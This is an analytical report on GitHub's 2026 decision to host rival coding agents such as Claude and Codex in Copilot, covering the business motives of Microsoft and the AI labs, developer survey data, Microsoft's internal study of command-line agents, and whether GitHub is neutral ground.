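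Microsoft planned to build its own agents as well as host those of its rivals. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, from June 2026, Nadella described Microsoft as a "trusted purveyor of a platform" on which other companies could build. He also named coding as one of three fields where Microsoft would concentrate on its own agents. Hosting rivals gives Microsoft some income if its own agents lose to theirs.

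### Would shutting rivals out have driven work away?

Alex Heath's newsletter Sources argued that if GitHub failed to become the layer connecting agents to code, developers could over time move their work and data elsewhere. Cursor was already managing whole programming tasks, from the first request to the finished change.

Yet GitHub had kept most outside agents out of Copilot until February 2026, and the repositories had stayed. Nadella and Daigle both said that competitors' code came to GitHub anyway. If so, GitHub did not need to host Claude to keep the code that Claude wrote.

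GitHub risked losing the work that developers do before their code reaches it. A developer who spends the day in Anthropic's app may describe the task, correct the agent and read the result there, opening GitHub only to merge the code. GitHub would still store the code, but Anthropic would have the developer's attention and subscription. This loss would be slower and less visible than developers moving their repositories elsewhere.

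### What hosting added to agents that already worked on GitHub

Rival agents could work on GitHub repositories well before the launch. Anthropic offered an integration that let Claude respond to comments on issues and pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex could propose a pull request from OpenAI's cloud. In the shop example, the team could already have paid Anthropic, given Claude access to the repository and asked it to fix the discount bug. A colleague would have reviewed the change under the same rules.

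Hosting changed what happened around that review:

| | Rival agent working from outside | Rival agent hosted in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The maker's app shows the work, and GitHub shows the result | GitHub shows a session log while the agent works |
| Steering | Mostly in the maker's app, or through comments | In GitHub, VS Code or the phone app |
| Billing | A separate account with the maker | The customer's Copilot plan |
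| Policy | The team grants access to each agent's software separately | An administrator turns agents on or off in Copilot's settings |

Visibility and steering mainly help teams that use more than one agent. Someone who uses only Claude Code can already watch and correct it in Anthropic's own tools, which may well suit that agent better. According to VentureBeat (2025), GitHub's approach gives customers flexibility, but perhaps a less polished experience than a product designed around a single agent.

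Billing helped GitHub more, because a company that already had Copilot could try Claude in February without approving a new supplier or buying another subscription, and GitHub kept the customer relationship. An extra agent on an existing contract is easy to sell for a company with the corporate reach that RedMonk's O'Grady described.

Agent HQ gave companies more control over how agents were used, but only in sessions that went through GitHub or VS Code. Microsoft's launch-day blog post, *The OS for Intelligence* (2026), claimed that Agent HQ pulls "every agent session" into a single governed view. However, a developer with a personal Anthropic account could still run Claude Code in a terminal, and their employer's Copilot settings would not stop it.

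### The argument from corporate buyers

GitHub's case is more convincing for large companies than for individual developers. An insurer with 2,000 programmers, some using Claude, some Codex and some Copilot, would have to negotiate three contracts and check the security of three suppliers. It would have to close three accounts whenever someone left, and if an agent damaged a payments system, investigators would first have to work out whose logs to read.

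Sanfilippo (2025), in *GitHub Agent HQ Brings Agent Governance, Third-Party Support*, argued that this is a familiar pattern with new technology. Staff adopt a tool enthusiastically, and managers later need software to control it. In his two examples from Microsoft's history, the spread of programming tools such as Visual Studio created a need for Team Foundation Server to manage teams' work with them, and the rush to Azure created a need for better monitoring and management of cloud use. Sanfilippo worked at Microsoft for 14 years before becoming an independent analyst of the company, so he knows these cases well, but he may also be more inclined than most to see Microsoft's product as the solution.

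Rodriguez told VentureBeat that an outside agent would work with a token, or digital key, that was "very locked down to what it can actually do". VentureBeat contrasted this with independent agents, which typically receive broad permissions across a whole repository. That overstates the difference a little, because GitHub already let customers choose which repositories an outside app could enter and protect important branches from direct changes. Agent HQ made the tighter limits standard, so teams did not have to set them up themselves.

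For audits, Nadella said companies would need to know "what agent did what at what time to what code base". The control plane's logs provide this information. A single bill makes it easier to see the total cost and compare teams. Sanfilippo noted that the usage dashboard showed which agents people used and how much code they produced, but not whether the work was worth the money, which customers had to judge from their own data.

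In its launch-day post, Microsoft also made an argument about lock-in, where leaving a supplier is too difficult to consider. It said a company using Agent HQ could change AI providers "without ripping out your infrastructure". That makes the company less dependent on Anthropic or OpenAI but more dependent on GitHub, because the permissions, logs and working habits that make agents interchangeable are all part of GitHub's system.

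The same post reported that "early pilots" had 75% shorter pull request times, tasks finished 55% faster and 84% more successful builds, but it gave no details of the pilots. The 55% figure matches an experiment GitHub published in 2022 on the original autocomplete Copilot, and the 84% figure matches a 2024 study of Copilot at the consulting firm Accenture. If those are the sources, these two figures are not evidence for using several companies' agents together.

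It is also unclear how many buyers had the problem yet. Customers told Forrester at Universe 2025 that their plans for agents were mostly aspirations, and one called the technology "a trust fall". For them, a control point was preparation for when agents became common. That may still have been a good reason to choose GitHub, since companies often set rules for a tool before allowing it.

### How analysts received the plan

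Katie Norton of the market research firm IDC saw Agent HQ as a significant change of strategy. She told TechTarget that GitHub was presenting itself as a home for both developers and agents, and as the "coordination fabric" that connects them with a company's policies. But she thought most organisations were at the earliest stage of the transition. Few had decided who was accountable for an agent's work or how to measure it. Her comments support GitHub's view of where the market was going, but suggest that demand for the control plane would take time to develop.

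*GitHub Boldly Maps Out The Agentic Development Universe* (Ashley, 2025) likewise described GitHub as changing from a platform for developers into one where people and AI systems work together. The French trade publication LeMagIT (2026), however, wrote that GitHub needed to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it was also betting on supervising agents and supplying them with proven tools.

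Jason Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy was optimistic about GitHub's reach. "It takes a big player to create a lasting ecosystem," he told TechTarget, adding that no other company had as many developers. He had doubts about the partners, most of which were AI model companies "trying to woo developers", and asked what GitHub could do to attract business-software companies such as SAP and Salesforce.

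The doubt is serious for a would-be two-sided platform. Large companies run much of their business on SAP or Salesforce, and the people who adapt those systems also write code. If a control point covered Claude and Codex but not the agents built into SAP's tools, such a company would have to manage agents in at least two places. Sanfilippo found that Microsoft's own agents for office workers also used a separate control plane, with no direct connection to Agent HQ.

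The list was incomplete even among coding specialists. Runtime's *GitHub calls HQ; Coding upstarts drop new models* reported that Cursor was apparently missing, although it was one of Copilot's strongest competitors. Cursor competes directly with VS Code, so it had more to lose than a model company from sending its users to Microsoft's software. Anthropic and OpenAI could sell their models through GitHub as well as through their own apps, so they were much easier to recruit.

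## Anthropic's and OpenAI's case: reach developers where they already work

Anthropic and OpenAI each gave GitHub a short statement when it announced Agent HQ in October 2025, and another when it launched their agents in February 2026. Both times, they said much the same thing, that agents should be on GitHub because programmers already worked there. But companies write launch statements partly to please their host, and GitHub published these. The statements omit most of the labs' potential gains and don't mention their potential losses.

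### The launch statements

In a statement for GitHub's announcement in October, Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said Claude would pick up issues, create branches, commit code and respond to pull requests "like any other collaborator". He said agents and developers would build together "on the infrastructure you already trust". His argument was close to GitHub's own. Teams had already decided whom to trust with their code, and Krieger accepted that Claude would be easier to adopt if it worked under those arrangements.

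In February, Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform, told GitHub that the company was bringing Claude in "to meet developers where they are" and wanted to give them reasoning power "right where they need it". She put the case more plainly than Krieger but gave no new reason.

Alexander Embiricos, OpenAI's product lead for Codex, repeated most of his October statement in February. In both, he begins by recalling that the first Codex model helped power Copilot, endorses GitHub's vision of "meeting developers wherever they work", and ends with Codex reaching "everywhere code gets written". He was excited in October to bring Codex to "millions more developers" who used GitHub and VS Code, and said in February that millions more could now use it "directly in their primary workspace".

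That phrase was new, and generous for a competitor. OpenAI had its own apps for Codex, yet Embiricos described Microsoft's website and editor as the main place where programmers worked. He may just have been polite, but he was also right, since so few people used Codex at the time.

The stated motives are reach and convenience. None of the four statements mentions revenue, corporate purchasing or the rivalry between the two labs. Any other motive is inferred from how Copilot works and from what the labs did elsewhere.

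### What a lab gains as a guest

As guests, the labs could reach Copilot's paying subscribers (4.7 million in January 2026), though not the rest of GitHub's 180 million developers.

That was still a large audience for OpenAI. Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February, according to figures from Thibault Sottiaux, who runs it, reported by Dong Jing of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Embiricos's "millions more" was therefore a fair count of the people who could try Codex once GitHub had extended it to every paid plan, if their administrators allowed it, though it was unclear how many would use it.

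The labs also gain easier corporate approval, though this is an inference. Companies that already buy Copilot can try the agents without taking on a new supplier, which spares the labs security and contract checks that may last months.

This probably matters most with cautious or smaller customers, because Anthropic has become good at selling to big ones. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing for a share sale listed 11,900 customers above $100,000.

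The labs can also earn money from the use of their models. Customers of GitHub's own agent can switch from a Claude model to a rival's at any time, but any model revenue from a session with the Claude agent goes to Anthropic. A lab that believes its model works best in its own harness has good reason to offer the two together in Copilot.

Selling models through other companies' products was also normal business for Anthropic. In February 2026 its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, with a little over $2.5 billion, or about 18%, coming from Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Much of the rest came from customers who paid to use Claude models in their own software. In August, the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) still described such sales as Anthropic's main source of income.

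The revenue motive is harder to infer for OpenAI. Microsoft had its own rights to OpenAI's models, so what OpenAI earned from a Codex session in Copilot depended on the agreement between the two companies. Both labs also had a wider relationship to maintain with Microsoft, which was their investor and cloud supplier.

### What a lab gives up

A developer who uses Claude through Copilot is GitHub's customer. If the developer is unhappy with Claude, they can select Codex from the same menu, and Anthropic may never learn why they switched.

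The labs learn a lot from customers who come to them directly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed Codex usage among people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. It found that more than 10% of users ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week, and that 26.6% used "skills", shareable instructions for complex tasks. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person over eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

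A company can use findings like these to decide what to build next, but it learns less from customers it serves through a host. Most Claude models in Copilot run under zero data retention, so Anthropic does not keep the prompts or the answers.

Copilot could also take customers away from the lab's own product. Suppose a developer runs ten Claude sessions a month in Copilot, each using $2.00 of computation at list price, and GitHub passes the full $20 to Anthropic. If the developer had never paid for Claude before, all of it is new revenue. But if the developer cancels a $100-a-month subscription with Anthropic to use Copilot instead, Anthropic loses $80 a month, before counting any change in its computing costs. With these invented figures, Anthropic needs four new customers through Copilot to make up for each subscriber it loses.

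The labs had little control over price while GitHub charged the same for every session. They regained some in June, when GitHub switched to the labs' list prices. If Anthropic cuts the price of a model, Copilot customers should now pay less to use it.

But the labs compete on more than list prices. In July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang (2026), OpenAI reset everyone's usage limits to celebrate each additional million users and temporarily removed a cap on use within any five-hour period. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, according to Dong. Neither lab could do this for Copilot subscribers on its own, because GitHub decides how much use Copilot plans include.

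The labs also have less say over the design, because GitHub decides where the agent appears, what it can access and which models customers can choose. This may become a bigger problem for OpenAI, which no longer sees Codex as a product only for programmers. Knowledge workers made up about 20% of its users by June and were growing more than three times as fast as developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). They mainly used it to make things like reports and spreadsheets, and few of them would look for that on a site for storing code.

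In July, OpenAI merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, file handling and other office tasks. Codex on GitHub still does its original job of changing code in a repository.

### Direct sales of Claude Code and Codex

Neither lab treated GitHub as a replacement for its own product. OpenAI also released a desktop app for Codex that February. Eight days after Agent HQ's launch, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year and that its weekly users had doubled in six weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

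The labs and the press have published several figures since then. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported an early count of Codex users in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026) gave the latest count in October, citing the American media company Every. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they scale up recent sales to a full year.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Size | Reported by |
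|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion a year | Axios |
| 4 March | Codex | 1.6 million weekly users | Kahn |
| 2 June | Codex | Over 5 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| June | Claude Code | Over $14 billion a year | Huxiu |
| August | Codex | 20 million weekly users | Huxiu |
| October | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 40 million weekly users | Jiqizhixin |

The Codex figures up to June are the most useful, because from July OpenAI counted Codex together with ChatGPT Work. Zimubang also complained that OpenAI had not explained what made someone an active user. The August figure may therefore include office workers who never wrote any code, and the October figure certainly could. For Claude Code, the February figure comes from Anthropic and the June figure from the press.

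Even with these caveats, both products grew enormously while they were also available in Copilot. Any direct customers who left for GitHub were too few to stop that growth. Claude Code's growth slowed in the summer, but Codex is a likelier explanation than Copilot. Huxiu reported that the tracking firm TickerTrends put Claude Code's growth at 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex.

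OpenAI's stated motive, reaching more developers, was a strong reason to join in February, when Copilot had several times as many paying subscribers as Codex had weekly users. By October, OpenAI's combined count was more than eight times Copilot's January subscriber total, although it included people who paid nothing. So OpenAI probably now gets more from GitHub's corporate contracts than from its audience.

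OpenAI was also pursuing the same corporate customers directly. In November, it was promoting Codex to businesses in competition with Anthropic, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its business with companies had doubled in the third quarter. A company that wants Codex can therefore hear from sales staff at both OpenAI and GitHub.

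### The conditions Anthropic sets

Anthropic has made demands even when offering its models through GitHub. When GitHub (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it told customers that Anthropic would keep their prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days. Anthropic needed this data for its safety classifiers, which automatically look for harmful use, and would not train its models on it. This was still a lot to ask of companies, because prompts to a coding model can contain source code they have never shown to outsiders.

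Three days later, GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot after an announcement by Anthropic, and apologised for the disruption. Anthropic's other models kept working. By 1 September customers could use Fable 5 again, and GitHub added Fable 5.1 on the same retention terms (GitHub, 2026).

Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again with data retention by default. The model is off by default on business plans, and an administrator who turns it on acknowledges Anthropic's retention requirement by doing so, according to GitHub (2026). In August, GitHub had begun turning on models by default for business customers who had not chosen otherwise. *Global model policy generally available* (2026) makes an exception for models outside GitHub's own data retention agreement and gives Fable 5 as an example. GitHub was willing to sell a model that did not meet its usual terms, but it let each customer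 decide whether to accept Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic seems to have lost some business because of the retention rule. Microsoft temporarily barred its own employees from using Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the rule, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. One concern was that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, people at a competing company might read it during an investigation. Microsoft was selling the model to customers during the review.

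Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists Fable's retention problems among several likely causes, along with a strong new model from OpenAI. Anthropic also discussed the issue in its share-sale filing but kept the retention rule, which suggests that it was prepared to lose some sales, through GitHub and elsewhere, so that it could monitor how people used its strongest models.

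Anthropic's bargaining power here came from its models, not its agent. GitHub listed ten places where customers could select Fable 5.2, including GitHub's own coding agent, but did not mention the Claude partner agent. Anthropic could probably have set the same condition even if Claude Code had never come to GitHub. OpenAI has kept a different kind of control through its Codex extension for VS Code, which can offer models that a company's Copilot policies do not govern.

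Some large customers can use the Fable models without data retention, but only until the end of 2026. After that they will have to adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that Anthropic is still rolling out. It will let eligible companies keep the data in their own storage, under their own encryption keys, while automated safety monitoring continues.

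## The case that Microsoft was responding to a weakness in Copilot

Reporters and analysts who follow Microsoft often wrote that developers were leaving Copilot for other tools, which neither GitHub nor the labs mentioned. Their accounts suggest that Microsoft let rival agents into Agent HQ because customers, and even its own engineers, had begun to prefer those agents to Copilot.

### Claude Code inside Microsoft

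In January 2026, The Verge reported that Microsoft was encouraging thousands of its employees, including some with no coding experience, to use Claude Code. The story, reproduced in Digitpatrox's *Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*, relied on unnamed sources. CoreAI, the division that runs GitHub, had been testing the tool for months, and the division behind Windows, Outlook and Teams had just asked staff to install it. Fortune (2026) gave a similar account on 24 January.

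Microsoft expected its software engineers to use both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot and to report how they compared. Frank Shaw, its communications chief, told The Verge that companies "regularly test and trial competing products" to understand the market. A spokesperson gave LeadDev the same answer on the day Claude and Codex became available in Copilot.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete. A company that makes a coding agent should know how its competitors' agents work, and asking engineers to compare them is a normal part of testing. Microsoft also provided Claude Code in addition to Copilot, which 91% of its engineering teams used, according to a figure the company gave The Verge in 2025. But a test doesn't need thousands of people, and a designer building a prototype isn't doing much comparison. *Microsoft's unusual test*, from the German outlet heise, compared Microsoft to a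 baker who regularly buys a large bag of rolls from a competitor, either because he is studying the market very closely or because his own rolls don't meet his needs.

Besides testing Anthropic's products, Microsoft had become one of the company's biggest customers. It also let its salespeople count sales of Anthropic's models towards their Azure targets. Normally only Microsoft's own products and OpenAI's models counted.

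The January report cannot have prompted Agent HQ, which GitHub had announced three months earlier. Most of the events it described also came too late to have influenced the plan, since Microsoft's divisions only began getting access to Claude Code in late 2025. Engineers' enthusiasm for Claude Code may have made Microsoft more eager to go ahead with the launch. But if a weakness in Copilot explains the original plan, that weakness must have been visible by the summer of 2025.

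### Signs of trouble before Agent HQ

Microsoft's chief executive had seen a weakness in Copilot months before Agent HQ opened to rival agents. In July 2025, *Microsoft Fumbled Its Lead in AI Coding* (Dotan, 2025) reported, citing one person briefed on the situation, that Satya Nadella had made beating Cursor a top priority within the previous month and was putting enormous pressure on the GitHub team. GitHub staff complained that Microsoft's executives sent mixed messages about whether Copilot should reach more people or make more money. Microsoft had previously taken losses to gain users but was becoming more careful about profit margins.

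Copilot was falling behind among developers who tried new tools first, but it was still much larger than Cursor. According to the same article, it had 15 million users in April 2025, four times as many as a year earlier, while Cursor had reported one million in March.

Hireology was one customer that had paused Copilot in favour of Claude Code. Scott Gainous, who runs its engineering, told TechTarget that Agent HQ was "right at the heart of what I'm trying to solve for my team". Copilot had by then offered Anthropic's Claude models for a year, so access to those models had not been enough to keep his team.

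Hireology is the clearest example of a customer that GitHub might win back by hosting rival agents, but it is only one company, and Gainous spoke of a possible return months before he could try Claude on GitHub. The more cautious customers Forrester met at the same conference were unlikely to leave Copilot for Claude Code that autumn.

### Survey evidence on Copilot and its rivals

The best figures on how many developers use each tool come from two surveys by JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) covers more than 10,000 professional developers surveyed in January 2026, the month before the launch. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 surveyed from May to July. The table shows the share of developers who used each tool at work.

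| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |

Copilot was still the most widely used tool when GitHub opened it to rivals, but its share was 29%, the same as in mid-2025. Claude Code's share was about 3% in mid-2025 and, based on the growth rate JetBrains gives, about 12% in September, the month before GitHub announced Agent HQ. That growth was reason enough for Microsoft to worry, but Copilot was still more than twice as widely used as Claude Code when Microsoft made its plan, and Copilot's decline began after the launch.

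By the summer of 2026, 31% of developers used Claude Code more than any other AI coding tool. In January, its users were happier than those of any competing product, with 91% saying they were satisfied.

JetBrains has an interest in the results because its editors compete with VS Code, it sells AI coding tools, and it offers Claude, Codex and Copilot inside its editors much as GitHub does. But it set quotas for each region and weighted the answers to correct for how familiar people were with its products. Most of January's respondents came from social media adverts that did not mention AI. The two surveys were separate, so a change of two or three points would mean little, but Claude Code's share more than doubled. The figures are less clear for partner agents, because a developer who ran Claude inside Copilot might have ticked either name.

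Surveys differ on which tool was ahead. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, surveyed nearly 1,000 of them in January and February 2026 and found that Claude Code was already the most used tool. According to COR Summit's summary, 46% named it the tool they loved most, compared with 19% for Cursor and 9% for Copilot. People who answer a newsletter's survey about AI tools probably try new ones sooner than most, which may be why Claude Code did better here than in the JetBrains survey from around the same time.

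Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) contains evidence against this explanation. In its April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, most preferred working with a single agent. The favourites for this were Copilot (65%) and Claude Code (50%), and respondents could evidently choose both.

Company size may explain much of the disagreement. COR Summit reported that in the Pragmatic Engineer survey, Claude Code reached 75% at the smallest companies, but Copilot led with 56% at those with more than 10,000 employees. The survey's write-up, copied in The Pixel Pioneers' *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), attributes Copilot's lead there to Microsoft's skill at selling to large companies and bundling Copilot with its other products. JetBrains likewise found in January that Copilot's share rose to 40% in companies with more than 5,000 employees.

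Copilot was stronger where employers chose the coding tools than where developers chose their own. The day before the launch, Orosz (2026) wrote in *Deepdive* that almost every tech company seemed to be changing its coding tools. Eighteen months earlier, the usual approach had been to buy a Copilot licence and use ChatGPT. If large employers began reconsidering their tools too, Copilot could lose its safest customers.

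Claude Code was also becoming visible on GitHub. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated the day after the launch that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits there. Those developers had left Copilot or never used it, but they still stored their code with Microsoft. This was bad for Copilot but fairly good for GitHub, whose executives had predicted it.

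### Microsoft's study of its own engineers

Microsoft later published evidence on how the two companies' tools performed among its own engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), by Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, covers tens of thousands of engineers between 5 January and 29 April 2026. The engineers had access to Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, or both. Each is an agent that a programmer runs from the command line, a window for typing instructions to the computer.

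In one part of the study, the researchers examined who adopted Copilot CLI and who kept using it. They excluded everyone who had a Claude Code licence or had lost one, as well as two large divisions where most people could get one, so that the remaining engineers all faced the same choice between trying Copilot CLI and continuing without a command-line agent. They counted engineers as having adopted the tool when they first opened it, and as having kept using it if they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting that day.

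Colleagues made the biggest difference to whether an engineer tried Copilot CLI. Where more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than where nobody had. For example, if an engineer in a group without users had a 5% chance of trying the tool in a given week (an invented figure), the chance in the other group would be about 14%. Having a manager who used it raised the odds by 82%. Engineers who wrote more pull requests before the rollout were more likely both to try it and to keep using it, while seniority and years at Microsoft mattered much less.

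Engineers who had used Copilot the most in their code editor had 83% higher odds of trying the command-line version than those who had never used Copilot in their editor. But earlier Copilot users had 12% to 15% lower odds of sticking with the command-line version. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that this was because they had a familiar tool to go back to.

The other part covered both tools and measured output as the number of pull requests merged within 28 days of being opened. The researchers estimated how many pull requests engineers who used either tool in the first week of the rollout would have merged without it. They based this estimate on 15 months of earlier data and the output of engineers who never used either tool. They also compared individual engineers' weeks with and without the tools.

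| Comparison | Difference in merged pull requests |
|---|---|
| First-week adopters of either tool, against the estimate without it | +24.0% |
| Weeks with three days of use, against the same engineer's weeks without | +15.0% |
| Weeks with five or more days of use, against weeks without | +50.1% |
| Weeks with any Claude Code use, against weeks without | +11.4% |
| Weeks with any Copilot CLI use, against weeks without | +24.9% |

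The 24.0% estimate has a wide margin of error, from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, which is not a clear sign of fading. When the researchers ran the same calculation on a date in October 2025, before the rollout, they found no effect, as expected.

The last two rows compare the tools, using only engineers who had tried one of them. Someone who normally merged ten pull requests a month would merge about eleven with Claude Code and between twelve and thirteen with Copilot CLI. This surprised the researchers, because other comparisons from early 2026 generally favoured Claude Code. They suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft better because GitHub could adapt it to how Microsoft's engineers work.

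There are good reasons not to treat this result as general evidence against the view that Copilot was the weaker product. Microsoft gave Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, so the two groups may have been working on quite different software. The comparison also left out engineers who used both tools, who were best placed to judge between them. Finally, merging more pull requests with a tool is different from preferring it, and the study's adoption figures don't show which tool engineers would have picked because they cover only Copilot CLI.

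Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Counting merged pull requests rewards small, frequent changes and can miss a fall in quality. People who adopt a new tool early may differ from those who don't, and engineers may use agents more in weeks when their work is easier. The data came only from Azure DevOps, another Microsoft service for storing code, so the study missed work done on GitHub. They also acknowledge that Microsoft owns GitHub and sells AI tools. They write that they felt no explicit pressure, but that their position may have influenced their questions and interpretation.

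### The cancelled Claude Code licences

The study ends on 29 April because, shortly afterwards, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Engineers switching after that would have been following instructions, but this would have looked like a preference for Copilot.

The Verge first reported in May that Microsoft was cancelling Claude Code licences. Rajesh Jha, who ran the division behind Windows and Office, called Claude Code "an important part of that learning" in an internal memo, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*. He wrote that with Copilot CLI, Microsoft could work directly with GitHub to adapt the tool to its own code and security requirements. A week later, The Verge's Tom Warren wrote in *GitHub faces a fight for its survival at Microsoft* (2026) that the company was cancelling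 the licences to get its developers to help improve Copilot.

The Verge's sources said cost was also a factor. Microsoft's financial year ended on 30 June, and cancelling the licences by then would cut its running costs from the start of the next one. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, took the cancellation as a sign of a wider problem, that using AI can cost a company more than paying people.

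Cost was probably a factor, but it is a weak explanation on its own. Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that large organisations can spend millions of dollars a year on these tools. That matters to the manager of a division, but it is small beside the roughly $190 billion Microsoft expected to spend on data centres and other investments in 2026. Microsoft also still has to pay for Anthropic's models if engineers choose them in Copilot CLI. The researchers used GitHub Copilot to help write their paper and analysis code, mostly with Claude Opus models.

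In one respect, the cancellations strengthen the case that Copilot had a problem. According to The Verge, Microsoft's developers preferred Claude Code to Copilot CLI, and the company had to take Claude Code away to get them to switch. If the January pilot was only a test, the developers who took part still preferred Copilot's rival. Kyle Daigle had called fighting developers' choices a losing battle, but Microsoft was now fighting the choices of its own staff.

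They are much weaker evidence of why GitHub opened Copilot to rivals, a decision at least six months old by then. Microsoft's interests also differed in the two cases. When a customer runs Claude through Copilot, Microsoft keeps the customer and gets paid, but when one of its own engineers runs Claude Code, it pays Anthropic and GitHub learns nothing about how to improve its own agent. Microsoft could reasonably have made both decisions whether it was confident in Copilot or worried about it.

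### Why hosting rivals was the response

Microsoft tried several other ways to respond to a weakness in Copilot. Early in 2026 it was reorganising GitHub's teams to add more agent features and fend off Anthropic and Cursor, according to a Business Insider report described in ITPro's *Microsoft is shaking up GitHub in preparation for a battle*. It also considered buying Cursor, Warren reported. In May, The Information reported that Jay Parikh, the head of CoreAI, had been privately warning colleagues that GitHub faced a critical threat. Microsoft did not immediately respond to MT Newswires' request for comment (*Market Chatter*, 2026).

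These reports leave little doubt that Microsoft's leaders were worried, at least by the spring. They don't explain why the company would invite competitors into its product, since a business losing customers might just as easily shut rivals out.

GitHub let Claude models into Copilot in October 2024, when Copilot was still earning nearly all the money in the market, so selling a competitor's technology was not in itself a sign of trouble. It agreed to host rival agents, a larger concession, only a year later, after Claude Code had become popular and Nadella had begun pressing the team about Cursor. That timing fits the view that Microsoft was reacting to competition.

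The choice of partners fits this explanation less well. Customers like Hireology were leaving Copilot for Claude, but only 3% of developers used Codex at work in January 2026, and GitHub had also invited Google, Cognition and xAI. Cursor, the rival that Nadella most wanted to beat, was missing, though that may have been Cursor's decision. If Microsoft had only wanted to stop customers leaving, it would have had little reason to bring in so many agents that few of them used. GitHub's own explanation, that nobody knows which agent will win, fits the choice better, and Codex's share had risen to 16% by the summer.

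Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, connects the two explanations. He writes that Microsoft had fallen behind in several AI products and realised by autumn 2025 that it needed a reset. It responded by betting on the software around the models rather than the models themselves, much as Nadella had described in the Patel interview. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, told Kahn that companies would not replace their developer tools and security systems "every time a new model drops".

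In coding, this strategy depends on the large companies where Copilot was still ahead. Tal Liani, an analyst at Bank of America, told Kahn that Microsoft's product "may not be the best", but that customers get good value if it is good enough and comes in a bundle. Adding Claude and Codex improved the Copilot bundle without requiring GitHub's own agent to catch up first. Kahn also notes a risk: OpenAI and Anthropic have started building the surrounding software themselves. OpenAI launched Frontier, its business platform, in February 2026, the same month Codex became available to Copilot customers on GitHub.

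## Whether GitHub is neutral ground

GitHub sells its own coding agent alongside Claude and Codex, so it competes with the companies it hosts. A neutral host would treat a rival's agent exactly as it treats its own. GitHub could offer the openness and choice its executives spoke of and still favour its own agent. Neutrality matters to agent makers deciding whether to come to GitHub and to customers deciding whether to trust the selection it offers. Microsoft had already favoured Copilot among its own staff by cancelling their Claude Code licences.

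Four tests cover most of what a guest or a customer might worry about:

1. **Admission.** Which competing agents can get in, and who decides?
2. **Features.** Can a guest do everything that Copilot's own agent can?
3. **Prices and defaults.** Who sets them, and whom do they favour?
4. **Own product.** Does GitHub steer work towards its own agent?

### Which agents GitHub admitted

GitHub promised agents from five companies in October 2025, but only Anthropic's and OpenAI's are known to have arrived. Google had seemed just as committed. Kathy Korevec, a director of product at Google Labs, said in GitHub's announcement of Agent HQ that developers would be able to assign work directly to Jules, Google's coding agent, with fewer manual steps. In February 2026 GitHub said it was still "actively working with" Google, Cognition and xAI, and expected their agents to reach its website, VS Code and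 Copilot's command-line tool.

GitHub's June 2026 documentation listed only Claude and Codex as partner agents. The evidence for later months is weaker, but VS Code's page on choosing a harness, which refers to February 2027 as a future date, lists Copilot, Claude and Codex. Jules, Devin and an xAI agent had therefore probably not joined by December 2026, more than thirteen months after the announcement, though a late or limited release is possible.

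Copilot does, however, offer models from rivals. It added xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 and already had Google's Gemini models. On 10 November 2026 GitHub (2026) added Gemini 4 Carbon in ten places, including its own coding agent. In the online shop example, a developer can therefore have a Google model fix the discount bug, but the model will work in GitHub's harness, with GitHub's instructions and tools. Google can sell its model this way but has no say in how the agent works. Cognition gains less from this because its main product is an agent.

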